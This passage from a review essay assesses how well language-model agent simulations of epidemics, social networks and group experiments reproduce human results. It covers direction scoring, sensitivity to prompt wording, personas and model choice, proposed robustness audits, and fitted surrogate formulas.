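They also tried a version in which agents earned 5 points a day plus 3 for every contact. The peak share of agents infected fell from about 50% to about 30%. No people have played this version, so the result is a prediction. *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information on voluntary quarantine* (McCool, Mkandawire and colleagues, 2026) describes further games planned for March to December 2027. These will randomly vary whether players see infections and quarantining among their own contacts or in the whole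 group. Simulated results published before the games begin would be forecasts, though only of a game. McCool and colleagues warn that players may follow rules more closely than they would in a real epidemic.

### Thirty experiments, scored by direction

In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) turned 30 classic studies of groups into simulations with 4 to 16 agents each. The studies cover subjects such as cooperation, gossip, markets and the spread of behaviour. Each simulation runs under two conditions that differ in one factor. The agents see only what a participant in their position would see, and ordinary code works out the consequences of their choices. The researchers ran every experiment five times with each of eight language models, using new agents each time.

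Zheng and colleagues scored only the direction of each effect:

agreement rate = runs with an effect in the human direction / all runs

reversal rate = runs with an effect in the opposite direction / all runs

net score = agreement rate − reversal rate

The remaining runs show no difference between the conditions. A simulation that always gets the direction right scores 1, one that always gets it wrong scores −1, and one whose differences are due to chance scores about 0. The table shows four of the eight models, including the best and the worst. The last column gives each model's net score when the researchers asked it directly which way the effect would go.

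| | Agreement | Reversal | Net score | Net score when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 66% | 21% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 29% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 53% | 27% | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 49% | 35% | 0.14 | 0.53 |

All eight models predicted effects better than their agents produced them, much as they did with the facts about people who inject drugs. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The expected effect is an increase in 27 of the 30 experiments, so a program that always answered "increase" would score 0.80 on the direct questions, and only GLM-5.3 scored higher. The agents can't use this shortcut because each sees only its own part of the experiment.

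Getting the direction of an effect right is a sensible minimum for a simulation meant to guide policy, because a reversed effect would lead to the wrong policy. This test ignores the size of the effect, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) scores separately.

A perfect simulation would not necessarily score 1 either, because small groups vary and repeating the experiment with eight new people would sometimes give the opposite result. If the true effect equals the standard deviation between runs, 84% of runs have the right direction and 16% the wrong one, for a net score of 0.68. Zheng and colleagues have no repeated human runs, so we don't know what score people would get.

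The models did worst on the seven experiments about networks and communication, which most closely resemble the spread of rumours and habits. Their average net score on these was 0.01, no better than chance.

### Clustered networks and the spread of a habit

One of the 30 experiments tests an old question about how network structure affects diffusion. A virus or a piece of news usually needs only one contact to spread, so it should travel fastest through scattered ties, because ties within a tight circle of friends mostly lead to people who already have it. But if people take up a new behaviour only after several friends have, a tight circle may help it spread.

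Suppose people form a ring, each tied to the two nearest people on either side, and each takes up a habit once two of their contacts have. If two neighbours start, the next person along knows both and joins in, then the next, until everyone has the habit. If the same number of ties connect people at random, the two starters often have no contact in common, and then the habit stops with them.

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested how network structure affects the spread of behavior among 1,528 members of an online health community. Centola randomly assigned each person to a place in a clustered network or a random one, and ran six pairs of these networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network. Everyone in a pair had the same number of "health buddies", six or eight. Participants were anonymous and could not talk to one another. One person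 in each network started the process, and whenever someone registered for a health forum, that person's buddies were emailed an invitation.

After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration had spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one, and a third raised the likelihood further, but by less. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation came back to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

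Zheng and colleagues rebuilt this with 16 agents, each with four contacts, over four rounds. Across all eight models, the clustered network did better in 25% of runs and worse in 40%. They describe one run in detail:

| | Clustered network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| New adopters after round 1 | 4 | 3 |
| New adopters after rounds 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Agents who ever received an invitation | 8 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
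| Share of invited agents who adopted | 50% | 50% |

In the clustered network, the four agents that linked the starting area to the rest all declined, so news of the behaviour never reached six agents. The random network had no such bottleneck.

The run also suggests that repeated invitations did little to persuade the agents. By the second round, 9 of the 16 agents in the random network had adopted, including the two initial adopters. A typical holdout would then have had two or more contacts who had adopted, yet no more agents adopted in the last two rounds. If each agent accepts or refuses regardless of how many contacts have adopted, the behaviour spreads as news does, and scattered ties spread it better. One run can't establish this, but Zheng and colleagues could check it by reporting how the chance of adoption changes with the number of invitations, as Centola did.

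The simulation's small size may also have made it less likely to reproduce the human result. In a random network of more than a hundred people, invitations from the early adopters are spread thinly, so few people get two. In a random network of 16, the invitations soon overlap, so clustering makes less difference. Nobody has tried the experiment with 16 people.

Zheng and colleagues have evidence that their simulations can produce the effects seen in people. They asked GLM-5.3 to write fixed decision rules for the agents, and these rules scored 0.85 overall. Averaged over five runs, the rules produced effects in the same direction as the human results in all 30 experiments, including this one. But GLM-5.3 had full information about how each simulation works when it wrote the rules. The results therefore prove that some behaviour would produce the effect in a network of 16, but not that human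 behaviour would.

### An effect the agents reproduced

The agents did much better in a game about contributing to a common fund. Four players each decide how much to put in, and the program multiplies the total and shares it among everyone, so each player is tempted to let the others pay. In one condition, players can also pay to reduce the earnings of someone who gave too little. Punishment raised contributions in Fehr and Gächter's (2002) human experiment. It also raised them in 90% of the simulated runs and lowered them in none.

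In one run without punishment, average contributions fell over five rounds from 46% of what players could give to zero. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% in the second round and stayed there, although players punished others only at the start.

The agents may have recognised the game, which is one of the best known in economics. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic psychological effects appeared in agents only when the prompt named the experiment. Zheng and colleagues left the names of the studies out of their prompts. Recognition alone can't explain their results, because Centola's experiment is famous too. When they gave GLM-5.3's agents historical material about the classic studies, the net score fell slightly, from 0.45 to 0.41.

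A more likely reason is that punishment requires very little from the group. An agent that loses money for giving too little has an obvious reason to give more next time, and the outcome is the average of what the agents give. In the diffusion experiment, the outcome depends on whether a few agents in particular positions say yes.

### How correct beliefs can lead to the wrong group effect

Zheng and colleagues generalise this difference into an explanation they call a *bias cascade*. It borrows from Coleman's boat, a scheme in sociology in which a change in conditions affects what individuals believe and want, which leads them to act, and their actions combine into a group outcome. A simulation can get the beliefs right and still go wrong in how beliefs lead to actions or how actions combine.

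Agents can fail to reproduce a human result because they act differently on the same beliefs. Suppose a new rule raises the share of people who expect to benefit from cooperating from 25% to 75%, and the agents' beliefs change in the same way. If people cooperate exactly when they expect to benefit, their cooperation rate rises by 50 percentage points. If the agents cooperate whatever they believe, their rate stays at 100% and the rule has no effect. Something similar happened in an experiment on whether a comment's initial score influences later votes. In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe, all 12 agents upvoted a comment about longer library hours, whether its score started at −1, 0 or +1.

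Agents can also make each choice as often as people do and still respond to one another differently. Suppose two players, Anna and Ben, each choose 0 or 1 at random, and Anna repeats her choice in a second round. If Ben doesn't know what she chose, he repeats his own choice, and the two match half of the time. If he sees her choice, a human Ben copies it, so they always match, while a simulated Ben chooses the other number, so they never do. Showing Ben the choice therefore raises the match rate by 50 percentage points among people and lowers it by 50 among agents. But every player still chooses 1 half of the time in every round, so a researcher who compared people and agents one choice at a time would find no difference.

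These examples prove that such failures are possible. To find out whether they explain the results, Zheng and colleagues sorted the experiments by how many steps lie between the change and the outcome. At level 1 the change affects a single choice directly, at level 2 it passes through one response, at level 3 it builds up over several rounds, and at level 4 it also depends on strategy, on combining information or on passing it down through generations. If errors accumulate, agents should do worse at higher levels. Averaging the published scores for each experiment over all eight models gives this:

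| Level | Experiments | Average net score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.34 | −0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.29 | −0.23 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.08 | −0.65 | 1.00 |

The averages fall as predicted, and Zheng and colleagues report a significant decline in a regression with statistical controls. But the differences within each level are far larger than those between levels. For example, at level 4, every model got the experiment on problem-solving with intermittent contact right in every run, while the experiment in which neighbours in a network must pick different colours came out in the wrong direction in more than 80% of runs. Across the 30 experiments, the simple correlation between level and net score is −0.29. With so few experiments, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in eight.

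A decline would not be conclusive either, because effects that pass through more steps may also be smaller or more variable among people, and a faithful simulation would then reverse them more often. Zheng and colleagues assigned the levels by hand, and they acknowledge that agents who are too alike could have caused some of the failures. Two of the failures also have simpler explanations. When everyone upvotes, the score has no room to rise. In an experiment on sharing a common resource, the agents used up about two thirds of the stock in the first round under both conditions, which left almost nothing for the change in conditions to affect.

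Individual errors can cancel out as well as multiply. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in a repeated cooperation game on a network. The agents reproduced how cooperation in the group changed over time, but not the range of individual behaviour or the way people adapted to their neighbours. The bias cascade therefore explains how a simulation might fail but does not predict which simulations will.

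Centola's experiment would allow a more direct test, because it recorded how many invitations each person had received before registering. Researchers could make simulated participants register at the human rates for one, two and three invitations, and leave the rest of the simulation unchanged. If the clustered network then did better, the agents' decisions would explain the original failure. If it still did worse, the cause would be another part of the simulation, perhaps its 16-person network.

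## Sensitivity tests: changing the wording, the personas and the model

When researchers repeated Centola's experiment with agents, the choice of a 16-person network could have determined the result. So could less visible choices, such as the verb in a prompt, the layout of a persona or the company that trained the language model. In a sensitivity test, researchers change one of these choices, run the simulation again and compare the results.

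How to interpret a difference between two runs depends on what changed between them. Replacing a phrase in the prompt with a synonym leaves the simulated town the same, so if the epidemic then infects 60% of the agents instead of 40%, the difference reflects the prompt rather than the town. Replacing the language model should not change the result either, because the people it imitates stay the same. Giving the agents savings does change the town, and a simulation would be less believable if money made no difference to anyone.

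Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) warned in *Sense and Sensitivity* that a language model is a black box, so it is unclear whether agents carry out the behaviour researchers intended. Sensitivity tests can expose such a failure, but passing them is not evidence of realism. For example, agents that stay at home whatever they read would give stable results but would not be useful for studying epidemics.

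### Five edits in Dewberry Hollow

Williams and Hosseinichimeh used the version of Dewberry Hollow in which agents know their own symptoms and read the newspaper. They made five edits, ran each version five times, and compared how many agents went out.

| Original | Edit | Average effect on the share going out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent "knows about" the virus | "is aware of" | −1.5 points, not significant |
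| Agent "knows about" the virus | "learns about" | −10 points |
| Agent works to support itself | Agent works although it has enough savings | +9 points |
| 50 men's and 50 women's names | 100 women's names | 0 points, not significant |
| 50 men's and 50 women's names | 50 agents called Jose and 50 called Maria | −2 points, not significant |

The effects come from a regression:

m = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x² + β₃E

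m is the share of agents going out, x is the share of the town newly infected, and E is 1 for the edited version and 0 for the original. The coefficient β₃ is the average effect of the edit. A second version of the equation adds β₄xE, which lets the effect change as the outbreak grows.

For "learns", the first regression gives m = 0.94 − 27.03x + 196.66x² − 0.10E, where m is the share of agents who go out, x is the share of the town newly infected, and E is 1 under the edit and 0 under the original wording. When 2% of the town is newly infected, 48% of agents go out under the original wording and 38% under the edit. If R0 is 3, infected agents go out as often as everyone else and nobody is immune yet, each case infects 3 × 0.48 = 1.4 others under the original wording and 1.1 under the edit, so changing one verb removes most of the outbreak's growth.

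This isn't clearly a fault, since someone who has just learned of a virus may well be more alarmed than someone who has known about it for weeks. Williams and Hosseinichimeh predicted the effect for that reason. They also expected agents with savings to stay at home more, but these agents went out more. In the second regression, the difference was 2 points with no cases and 14 points when 4% of the town was newly infected. Williams and Hosseinichimeh suggest that the language model took the agents to enjoy their jobs. The sentence is easy to read that way because it describes someone who goes to work "even though" they don't need the money. An edit that mentioned the savings but not work would have been a better test.

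The three non-significant results do not show that the wording made no difference. Williams and Hosseinichimeh publish no standard errors for these effects. If the estimate of −1.5 points for "is aware of" had a margin of error of 5 points, the true effect could be −6.5 points, about two thirds of the effect of "learns". To show that two wordings are equivalent, researchers have to name the largest difference they would ignore, say 3 points, and run the simulation enough times to rule out anything larger.

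The significant results are also less certain than the regression implies, because it treats more than 300 simulated days as independent observations. Those days come from about ten runs, and all the days in a run belong to the same outbreak.

Williams and Hosseinichimeh say that names such as Betty and Jamal might matter, but they did not compare names of that kind. They also tested only the 2023 version of ChatGPT, when a run took two hours and cost about $2.

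Later work suggests that the problem did not end with that model. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, describe a tutorial in which the order of the prompt mattered as well as its wording. Khaokaew and colleagues report that minor changes of wording or context substantially changed their agents' decisions about reporting an illness. This seems inconsistent with their finding that a public health message barely changed the cities' averages, unless shifts in different groups cancelled out. They recommend simple, standardised prompts for policy work. These would make results easier to repeat, but the agents would still be sensitive to wording, and nobody would see how other wordings might have changed the results.

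### The same epidemic with 21 model configurations

In a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, Ross Williams (2026) ran the epidemic simulation with 21 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whether a given feature of the persona made an agent more or less likely to stay at home was the same in most configurations, but the size of the effect varied several-fold.

A disagreement of that size would produce very different outbreaks, even if cautious agents stay at home more in both models. Suppose cautiousness adds 0.5 to the log odds of staying at home in one model and 1.5 in another. An agent that otherwise had an even chance of staying at home would have a 62% chance in the first model and an 82% chance in the second.

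Williams found that a model's size, version, release date and knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end) did not predict how its agents behaved as a group. Picking the newest or largest model therefore doesn't avoid the problem, and a result from one model gives little indication of what its successor would do. A trait's effect on an agent's decision also changes when the agent's written reasons mention that trait. Asking agents to explain themselves, as the Dewberry Hollow prompt does, may therefore also affect the outcome.

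Williams concludes that such simulations are most defensible for qualitative claims and weakest for the numbers modellers usually want. This ranking is fair, but agreement on the direction of an effect is also limited evidence. The 21 configurations come from three companies whose training data probably overlap, so they can share mistakes, as the models in Zheng and colleagues' colour-matching experiment mostly did.

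Smaller comparisons fit the same pattern. When *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* ran the original Dewberry Hollow prompt on DeepSeek, every effect had the same sign as with ChatGPT, but the coefficient of the squared news term was −1.77 instead of −0.65. In the Baghdad epidemic game, Ferencz and colleagues got a later and flatter epidemic with Llama 3 70B than with Nemotron 120B. They also suggest that models with similar architectures behave alike, because DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 120B produced similar curves, but one pair of models with one run each is very weak evidence.

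Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind found with their simulated drug users that even the sensitivity to wording depends on the model, so a wording test on one model does not show how sensitive another model is.

### Personas made from survey answers

Turning a survey into personas requires choices that readers of the results rarely see. Michailidis and colleagues tested some of these choices on the platform that Larooij and Törnberg had built to study echo chambers. Their 500 agents represented respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey in which people rate parties and public figures from 0 to 100. The researchers turned a rating of 90 or more into a statement that the agent loves the group or person, and a rating of 10 or less into a statement that the agent hates them.

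The researchers removed partisan statements in three stages and ran each version ten times for 5,000 steps. In every version, the agents kept their ideology (such as "slightly liberal"), the issues they considered most important, and their demographic details. Before each simulation, the agents answered a questionnaire about the two parties.

| Persona | Gap between feelings toward own and other party | Views of the other party's members | Ties across party lines |
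|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points wider than in the survey | All hypocritical, selfish and mean | Almost none |
| Without loves and hates | Close to the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also without party | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided | Republicans near the real rate |
| Also without past vote | Narrower still | Less one-sided | Democrats near the real rate too |

Michailidis and colleagues took the real rate of ties across political lines from two studies of Twitter. In one, 21.5% of ties among American state legislators crossed party lines. In the other, which covered users who follow politicians, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. Neither group represents ordinary users. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and three other models gave similar results.

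Removing someone's party changes the content of the persona as well as its wording, so one would expect it to reduce polarisation. Surprisingly, the fullest description of the respondents produced the least realistic network. Real partisans also have a party and a voting record, yet some follow people on the other side.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is *salience*, how much an attribute matters to someone at a given moment. A survey makes people take a position on every question, including those they never think about, and a persona turns each position into a standing instruction. To test this, the researchers told half of the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. As the researchers removed political statements from the personas, the agents sorted themselves more by their feelings about soccer. Adding the soccer statement did not reduce political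 segregation, but a single sentence is a weak test of whether a persona with more non-political detail would.

Removing the same partisan statements from only the agents' public biographies made little difference, so the segregation comes mainly from what agents read about themselves rather than what they learn about others. This fits Larooij and Törnberg's finding that hiding biographies changed little.

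Larooij and Törnberg concluded that echo chambers may stem from the basic design of social media. But changing a few sentences in the personas, with that design held fixed, moved the network from almost complete segregation to roughly the real share of cross-party ties, so the segregation alone can't support their conclusion. Their comparisons between different feeds might still hold. Repeating all six of their platform changes with the reduced personas would test this.

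No version of the persona matched every benchmark. When the edits led Democratic agents to form enough ties with Republicans, the agents felt less hostile to the other party than the survey respondents did. Michailidis and colleagues therefore recommend using such edits to measure sensitivity, not to find the correct persona. They also ask researchers to publish their personas word for word, with the rules that turned survey answers into statements.

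### Seven settings varied at once

Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, ran 595 simulations of a social network with settings drawn at random from 1,024 combinations. They varied:

- the number of agents, from 64 to 4,096
- the base model, out of four small ones
- the shape of the follower network
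- whether agents with similar opinions started close together
- whether agents could see their own earlier survey answers
- whether a biased news account was present
- the mix of user types.

For most runs, they had first trained the models further on social media posts. To compare the settings they used η², the share of the variation between runs that one setting accounts for:

η² = (variation between the averages for each option) / (total variation between runs)

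| Outcome | Most influential setting | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Change in consensus | Base model, 9.0% | Seeing own answers, 2.8% |
| How easily a classifier recognises the text as AI-written | Base model, 26.6% | Seeing own answers, 26.4% |
| How often agents change their opinion | Number of agents, 23.0% | Base model, 20.0% |
| Change in how far connected agents agree | Initial similarity of neighbours, 8.8% | Number of agents, 3.7% |

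Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues call the base model the most important choice. It clearly has the largest effect on the change in consensus, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation, and the rest comes from chance, combinations of settings and the other choices. Its effect on the recognisability of the text is only negligibly larger than that of the next most important choice. The effect of the number of agents on changes of opinion is probably a by-product of how the researchers surveyed the agents, as they point out.

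The choice of model still influenced which way opinions moved. Consensus fell in 83% of runs with Minitaur, a version of Llama 3.1 designed to imitate human cognition, but in only 36% of runs with Gemma. Part of this difference may be because Minitaur's agents agreed more at the start (0.86 against 0.73, where 1 is unanimity), so their consensus had further to fall.

Some settings mattered only with certain models or population sizes. Consensus among Qwen's agents fell by 0.107 on average when they could not see their earlier answers, but hardly changed when they could. For Minitaur, it fell by 0.095 either way. In populations of 1,024, seeing earlier answers also made agents who changed their minds 7.5 percentage points more likely to join the majority, but it had no clear effect in populations of 64 or 256. A team that tested this setting only with Minitaur, or only in a small pilot, could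 reasonably have concluded that it was harmless.

Only the classifier compares the simulations with human data. It was trained on real and simulated message threads and was about 96% accurate. The measures of opinion have no human benchmark, so the experiments can rank settings by their influence on opinions but can't show which settings make opinions change as they do among people. The experiments also covered only small models, and results may differ for larger ones.

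### Repeating an echo-chamber study

Repeating another team's simulation tests all of its unreported choices together. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which agents discuss their opinions with neighbours who hold similar ones. They measured polarisation (the variance of beliefs) and the correlation between an agent's belief and its neighbours', which both rise in an echo chamber, and the average disagreement between neighbours, which falls.

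| Change over the simulation (original / repeat) | Polarisation | Correlation with neighbours | Disagreement with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free network (a few agents have very many ties) | +0.584 / +0.590 | +0.670 / +0.579 | −0.471 / −0.362 |
| Small-world network (tight clusters with a few long-range ties) | +0.584 / +0.520 | +0.400 / +0.296 | −0.185 / +0.023 |
| Random network | +0.936 / +0.460 | +0.486 / +0.353 | +0.164 / +0.048 |

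The repeat reproduced the original result on the scale-free network. On the small-world network, polarisation rose almost as much as in the original, but disagreement between neighbours rose slightly instead of falling, so one of the three signs of an echo chamber was missing. Sarangi and colleagues describe the overall result as a qualitative reproduction, but the repeat did not reproduce the ranking of networks by how much they polarise people. The random network had the largest increase in polarisation in the original and the smallest in the repeat.

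They offer two explanations. The original figures are single estimates from a random process, while theirs are averages of five runs, and the commercial model behind both studies, GPT-4o mini, may have changed in the meantime. They also ran the original code, and its results differed from the published figures in a similar way, which makes a mistake in their reconstruction less likely. Publishing the code is not enough to make such a study repeatable, since the company that owns the model can change or withdraw it.

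Sarangi and colleagues then moved the agents to a Twitter-like platform and changed parts of their design. With GPT-4o mini and the original memory, the correlation between neighbours' beliefs ended at 0.411. It was 0.295 without the prompt's reminder of each agent's own last opinion, and 0.193 with the reminder but a simpler memory. With Qwen3.5-4B in place of GPT-4o mini, it was −0.110. Polarisation rose in all of these versions, so the finding that opinions spread apart was more robust to these changes than the finding that neighbours come to agree.

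Another of their experiments shows how an ordinary technical limit can hide an effect. They tested whether a recommendation algorithm makes agents more active than a chronological feed does, and at first capped each agent at 12 actions per session.

| Condition (Qwen3.5-4B) | Chronological feed | Recommendation algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 actions | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Up to 20 actions | 15.6 | 16.9 |
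| Up to 20 actions, with instructions to reason first and act realistically | 2.1 | 2.1 |

When agents were limited to 12 actions, nearly all of them used all 12, and the two feeds looked alike. Raising the limit revealed a small, statistically significant difference. But people don't take 16 actions on a feed of ten posts, and when the researchers asked for realistic behaviour, the difference disappeared. Anyone who had run only one of these versions would have reported a definite answer about recommendation algorithms.

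### The call for robustness audits

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that researchers should have to run such tests before drawing conclusions. Their most striking evidence comes from ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

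Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. Only the layout varied, between a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list and a table. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents that both had the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs that both had the prose. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test on DeepSeek alone would have missed the problem.

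Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, in which small differences between agents grow as the agents interact. Their results against a computer opponent that always cooperates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A player facing that opponent earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so two players can differ by at most 2 points per round. The agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the prose, so they must have defected essentially every time, while the agents with the prose always cooperated. Interaction could not have amplified this difference, because the opponent cooperated whatever the agents did.

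The results with the list better support the idea of a butterfly effect. Agents given the list earned 3.54 points per round, 1.46 fewer than those given the table, which means that they defected 27% of the time. Their defection rate was 27 percentage points above that of the prose agents against a fixed opponent, and the gap grew to 76 when two agents with lists played each other, which is consistent with each defection provoking another. Epidemics and rumours may be less prone to such large shifts when many separate decisions add up, but this needs testing. Even in the game, changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds had a smaller effect, mostly moving cooperation by less than 10 percentage points.

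Ye and colleagues also simulated an echo chamber with 100 agents, and they distinguish between edits that should affect a result and edits that should not. Connecting more like-minded agents at the start raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. The structure of a network should affect who talks to whom, so this change is not a sign of fragility, but it does limit the claim to networks of a certain kind. The layout of a persona, however, is irrelevant to any claim about cooperation, so a result that depends on it reflects the software rather than cooperation.

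Their proposed audit asks researchers to:

1. state the claim
2. list the design choices it might depend on, and say which of these are relevant to the claim
3. decide in advance which edits to try and what would count as the claim surviving
4. report what changed
5. state the conditions under which the claim holds.

The verdict is then "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" or "inconclusive". A claim needs a few checks if the simulation is used only to suggest hypotheses, and the most testing if it is used to recommend a policy.

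The obvious objection to these tests is their cost. The audit scheme has 13 categories of design choice. With two options for each and 30 runs per version, testing them one at a time takes 14 × 30 = 420 runs, while testing every combination takes 2¹³ × 30, or about 246,000. At the $2 that a Dewberry Hollow run cost in 2023, the first approach would cost $840 and the second nearly half a million dollars. To limit the cost, Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim. But the Cookbook experiments show that it is hard to guess which choices those are, and that testing one at a time misses the effects of combining them. Varying all the settings at random, as Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues did, is a sensible compromise because every run provides information about every setting.

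### People are sensitive to wording too

Human behaviour also depends on wording. In survey experiments, more Americans have agreed that the government should "not allow" certain speeches than that it should "forbid" them, although the two amount to the same thing. A defender of these simulations can therefore argue that an agent that never reacted to wording would be less human. Ye and colleagues consider the broader objection that all empirical methods are sensitive to something. They answer that other fields have developed procedures for dealing with this sensitivity, but that no such procedures exist for simulations with language models.

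That answer leaves open whether a particular sensitivity is human, which researchers could test by giving people the same texts. The Dewberry Hollow prompt asks whether a named person should stay at home, so human readers can answer exactly the same question. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that Carol "knows about" the virus and half that she "learns about" it. The quantity of interest is

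D = (effect of the edit on agents) − (effect of the edit on human readers)

If human readers also become about 10 points more cautious, D is near zero and the two verbs evidently describe different situations, so the modeller has to decide which verb fits the outbreak. If readers treat the two versions alike, the agents' reaction is an artefact of the language model. Detecting a change from 48% to 38% with 80% probability takes about 380 readers per version, so the experiment would be fairly cheap. None of the sensitivity tests described here included this comparison with human readers.

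The same method would work for the layout of a persona. The defence that people also respond to wording looks weakest there, because a real person's willingness to cooperate can't depend on whether they are described in a paragraph or a table. Savings need a different comparison, because readers can only say what they think Carol should do if she has money in the bank. We need data on people with and without savings to learn whether savings keep people at home.

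## Replacing the language model with a fitted formula

If researchers can measure how an agent's chance of staying at home depends on everything that matters in its prompt, the simulation can draw each decision from a formula instead of running the language model. Modellers call such a formula a surrogate model. They have long fitted surrogates to other slow simulations, and *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports that these often reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude.

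For a society of language-model agents, the method has four steps:

1. List the inputs that vary in the agents' prompts, such as symptoms and the latest case figure.
2. Put the prompt to the language model a few hundred times, with different values of these inputs.
3. Fit a curve to the answers.
4. Run the population, drawing each decision at random with the probability that the curve gives.

The New York archetypes work similarly but need separate queries for every combination of inputs. A fitted curve also gives estimates for values between those the researchers tested.

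### A logistic curve in the SIR equations

The usual curve for a yes-or-no decision is the logistic one. If x is the percentage of the town reported as newly ill, the share of people who stay at home is

h(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

The parameter a sets how cautious people are when there are no cases, and b sets how strongly they react to news. With a = −3 and b = 2, about 5% of people stay at home when nobody is ill, 27% when x is 1%, 50% when x is 1.5%, and 73% when x is 2%.

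If the people who go out still have their usual number of contacts, the first two SIR equations become

dS/dt = −β(1 − h)SI/N

dI/dt = β(1 − h)SI/N − γI

Each case now infects R0 × (1 − h) × S/N others. With R0 = 3 and nobody immune, each case infects 2.2 people when 1% of the town is newly ill and 0.8 when 2% is. Growth stops when two thirds of the town stay at home, which happens when about 1.85% of the town is newly ill. Once 40% of the town is immune, growth stops when 44% stay at home, which happens when about 1.4% is newly ill.

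These equations flatten the epidemic, but they can't produce a second wave if people react to the current number of infections. In *Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025), Alutto, Cianfanelli and colleagues trace this result to work by Capasso and Serio in 1978. For a second wave, infections would have to fall, level off and rise again. When infections level off, people's caution does too, but the number of susceptible people is still falling, so infections can only keep going down.

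This argument fails when information is delayed, as it is in Dewberry Hollow's newspaper, because people may still be growing less cautious when infections level off. In *Interplay between risk perception, behaviour, and COVID-19 spread* (2021), people react to the number of patients in intensive care, which can produce a long plateau or several waves.

### Dewberry Hollow and Smallville on a laptop

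In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Igor Itkin applied the method to eight published simulations with a few dollars' worth of queries. For Dewberry Hollow, he fitted the formula to 462 of DeepSeek's decisions, and its coefficients had the same signs as in the original regression. When he ran an epidemic model with the fitted response, the peak was a seventh as high as without feedback, and the epidemic lasted roughly twice as long. The epidemic came in a single wave when R0 was high and in several when it was low.

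The formula matches the published patterns only in general form. It was derived from DeepSeek, while the patterns came from GPT-3.5, so the comparison does not show that a formula can reproduce the society of agents it was derived from. Itkin acknowledges that the original models still need to be run. Given Capasso and Serio's result, the response curve alone can't produce the repeated waves, so the epidemic model must contain another cause, such as a reporting delay.

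For Smallville, Itkin fitted one formula for whether an agent tells an acquaintance about the party and another for whether an informed agent attends. Itkin did not have Smallville's network, but about six acquaintances per agent is a reasonable guess. With that number, an average of 11.4 of the 25 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended, compared with 13 and 5 in the original. This supports the formulas only modestly, because the number informed ranged from about 7 with four acquaintances each to about 19 with ten. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, all 25 heard, so a formula that ignores who knows whom fails here.

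Itkin also checked whether a published pattern depends on the agents' behaviour. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The simulation reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. When Itkin chose who works by coin toss instead, the correlation was −0.998, because the program calculates output almost directly from the number of workers. Anyone who builds an epidemic simulation could run the same easy check before attributing a realistic curve to its agents.

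### What agents see and how long they remember

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* classifies simulations by whose behaviour each agent reacts to and by how long agents remember. Whose behaviour the agents react to determines whether one formula for the average agent can represent the whole population.

| Agents react to | Examples | Error of an average-agent formula in larger populations |
|---|---|---|
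| One figure that everyone sees | Dewberry Hollow's newspaper; the Reddit-style feed in OASIS | Shrinks towards zero |
| News shared within a community | The interest-based feed in OASIS | Levels off, and shrinks only if there are more communities |
| Their own contacts | Smallville; AgentSociety | Depends on the network, and can grow |

When everyone reads the same newspaper, the remaining error comes from chance. If each agent has a 50% probability of going out, the share that goes out typically differs from 50% by 5 percentage points in a town of 100 and by 0.5 points in a town of 10,000.

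Having more agents doesn't help if they read different news. Suppose half the town reads that nobody is ill and the other half reads that 4% are. With the logistic curve above, 5% of the first half and 99% of the second stay at home, which is 52% of the town. But applying the curve to the average report of 2% gives 73%. Itkin found an error of this kind in EconAgent's decisions about work, where two of five predictions made in advance failed because the response curve bends sharply. The predictions were added to the repository at the same time as the results, so outsiders can't confirm that they came first.

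The error in this example comes from averaging the news, and a program that gives each agent its own news can still use the same curve. Memory is harder to handle because the formula also needs the agent's past as an input. In the surrogate for AgentSociety, most of the polarisation disappeared when Itkin removed the agents' memory.

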